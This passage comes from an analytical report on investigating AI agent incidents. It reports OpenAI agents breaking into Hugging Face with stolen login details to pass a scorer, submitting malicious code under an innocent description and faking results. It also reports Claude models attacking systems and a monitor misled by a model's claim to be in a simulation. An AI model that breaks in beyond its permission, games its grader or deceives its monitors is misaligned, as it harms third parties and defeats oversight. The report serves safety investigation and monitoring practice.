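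Other agents went further before holding back. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. These agents can't have been wholly indifferent to harm. They seem to have given some harms enough weight to change their plans, but not to have given the break-in itself enough weight to stop it. Their restraint is also hard to explain by habit, or by a planner like C's that leaves harm out entirely.

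The record therefore points to a bad final goal as the main fault, one that gave too much weight to beating the scorer and too little to whether the agents had permission and whether they would harm Hugging Face. Their false belief about the scorer helps explain why they did harm in this way.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. They could not rule out that the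 model had deliberately misled them.

A sympathetic reader would tend to miss signs that the agents knew they were doing wrong, so this bias probably does not explain the evidence that they did know. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is less secure, because a sympathetic reader might have overlooked their attempts.

The agents had also faked commands or results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique but cannot rule out subtler cases. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning. A search for attempts to doctor the reasoning found none, so in this case the reasoning may be more trustworthy than some of the recorded actions.

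OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, and limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not say whether the agents had learned to value a passing score for its own sake.

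### Where false belief explains more

False beliefs explain more of the misbehavior in the Claude incidents than in the one involving OpenAI's agents. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had reason to doubt it had permission, and Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer doubt that the internet was real. OpenAI's agents often wrote that they lacked permission and attacked anyway.

Correcting one belief would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that the agent's goals were sound. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the scorer reads transcripts, so that submitting the calculated flag is worth 0.1 to it. If breaking into Hugging Face would give it a 0.3 chance of passing, and it gives the harm a weight of *h*, the attack is worth 0.3 − *h*. It attacks if *h* is below 0.2. If we tell it that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, submitting the flag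 is worth 1, and it has no reason to attack.

The agent changes course after a correction, just as A did, but its *h* is still below 0.2. We corrected its belief about what it would gain from the attack, whereas A had been wrong about the harm. This agent will probably do harm again the next time it can pass a test only by harming someone. To find out whether an agent has an acceptable goal, we have to correct what it believes about harm or permission and leave the benefit of the harmful act unchanged.

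### Records for the next diagnosis

Investigators need to know what the agent was told about its permissions and how its environment was set up. None of the Claude prompts specified which systems were off limits, which left room for Opus 4.7's mistake. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, so a similar mistake is a less plausible explanation for their behavior.

Investigators also need a timestamped record of everything the agent saw and did, because whether a belief was careless or biased depends on the evidence available to the agent at the time. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the timestamps, and resets of the agents' machines had erased parts of many transcripts. Developers should store these records where the agent cannot reach them, and keep separate network logs to compare with the transcripts.

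The record should include the agent's reasoning, but some reviewers should judge its actions without seeing that reasoning. noze reports that one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. The monitor had accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and concluded that nobody was being harmed. If an automated reviewer has to read the transcripts, it should be a different model from the ones under investigation, and people should check a random sample of its judgements.

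Developers should also preserve a working copy of the model and its environment, with access restricted if the model is dangerous. Investigators could then run intervention tests starting just before the harmful decision. A transcript alone doesn't allow this, and restarting a model with simulated responses may not reproduce what it faced on the real internet.

Runs in which an agent had the same opportunity but did no harm are as important as the runs in which it did harm. If six out of a thousand Claude runs that discovered the open internet had attacked, we would look for something unusual in those six, but if six out of ten had attacked, we would suspect a fault that the models shared.
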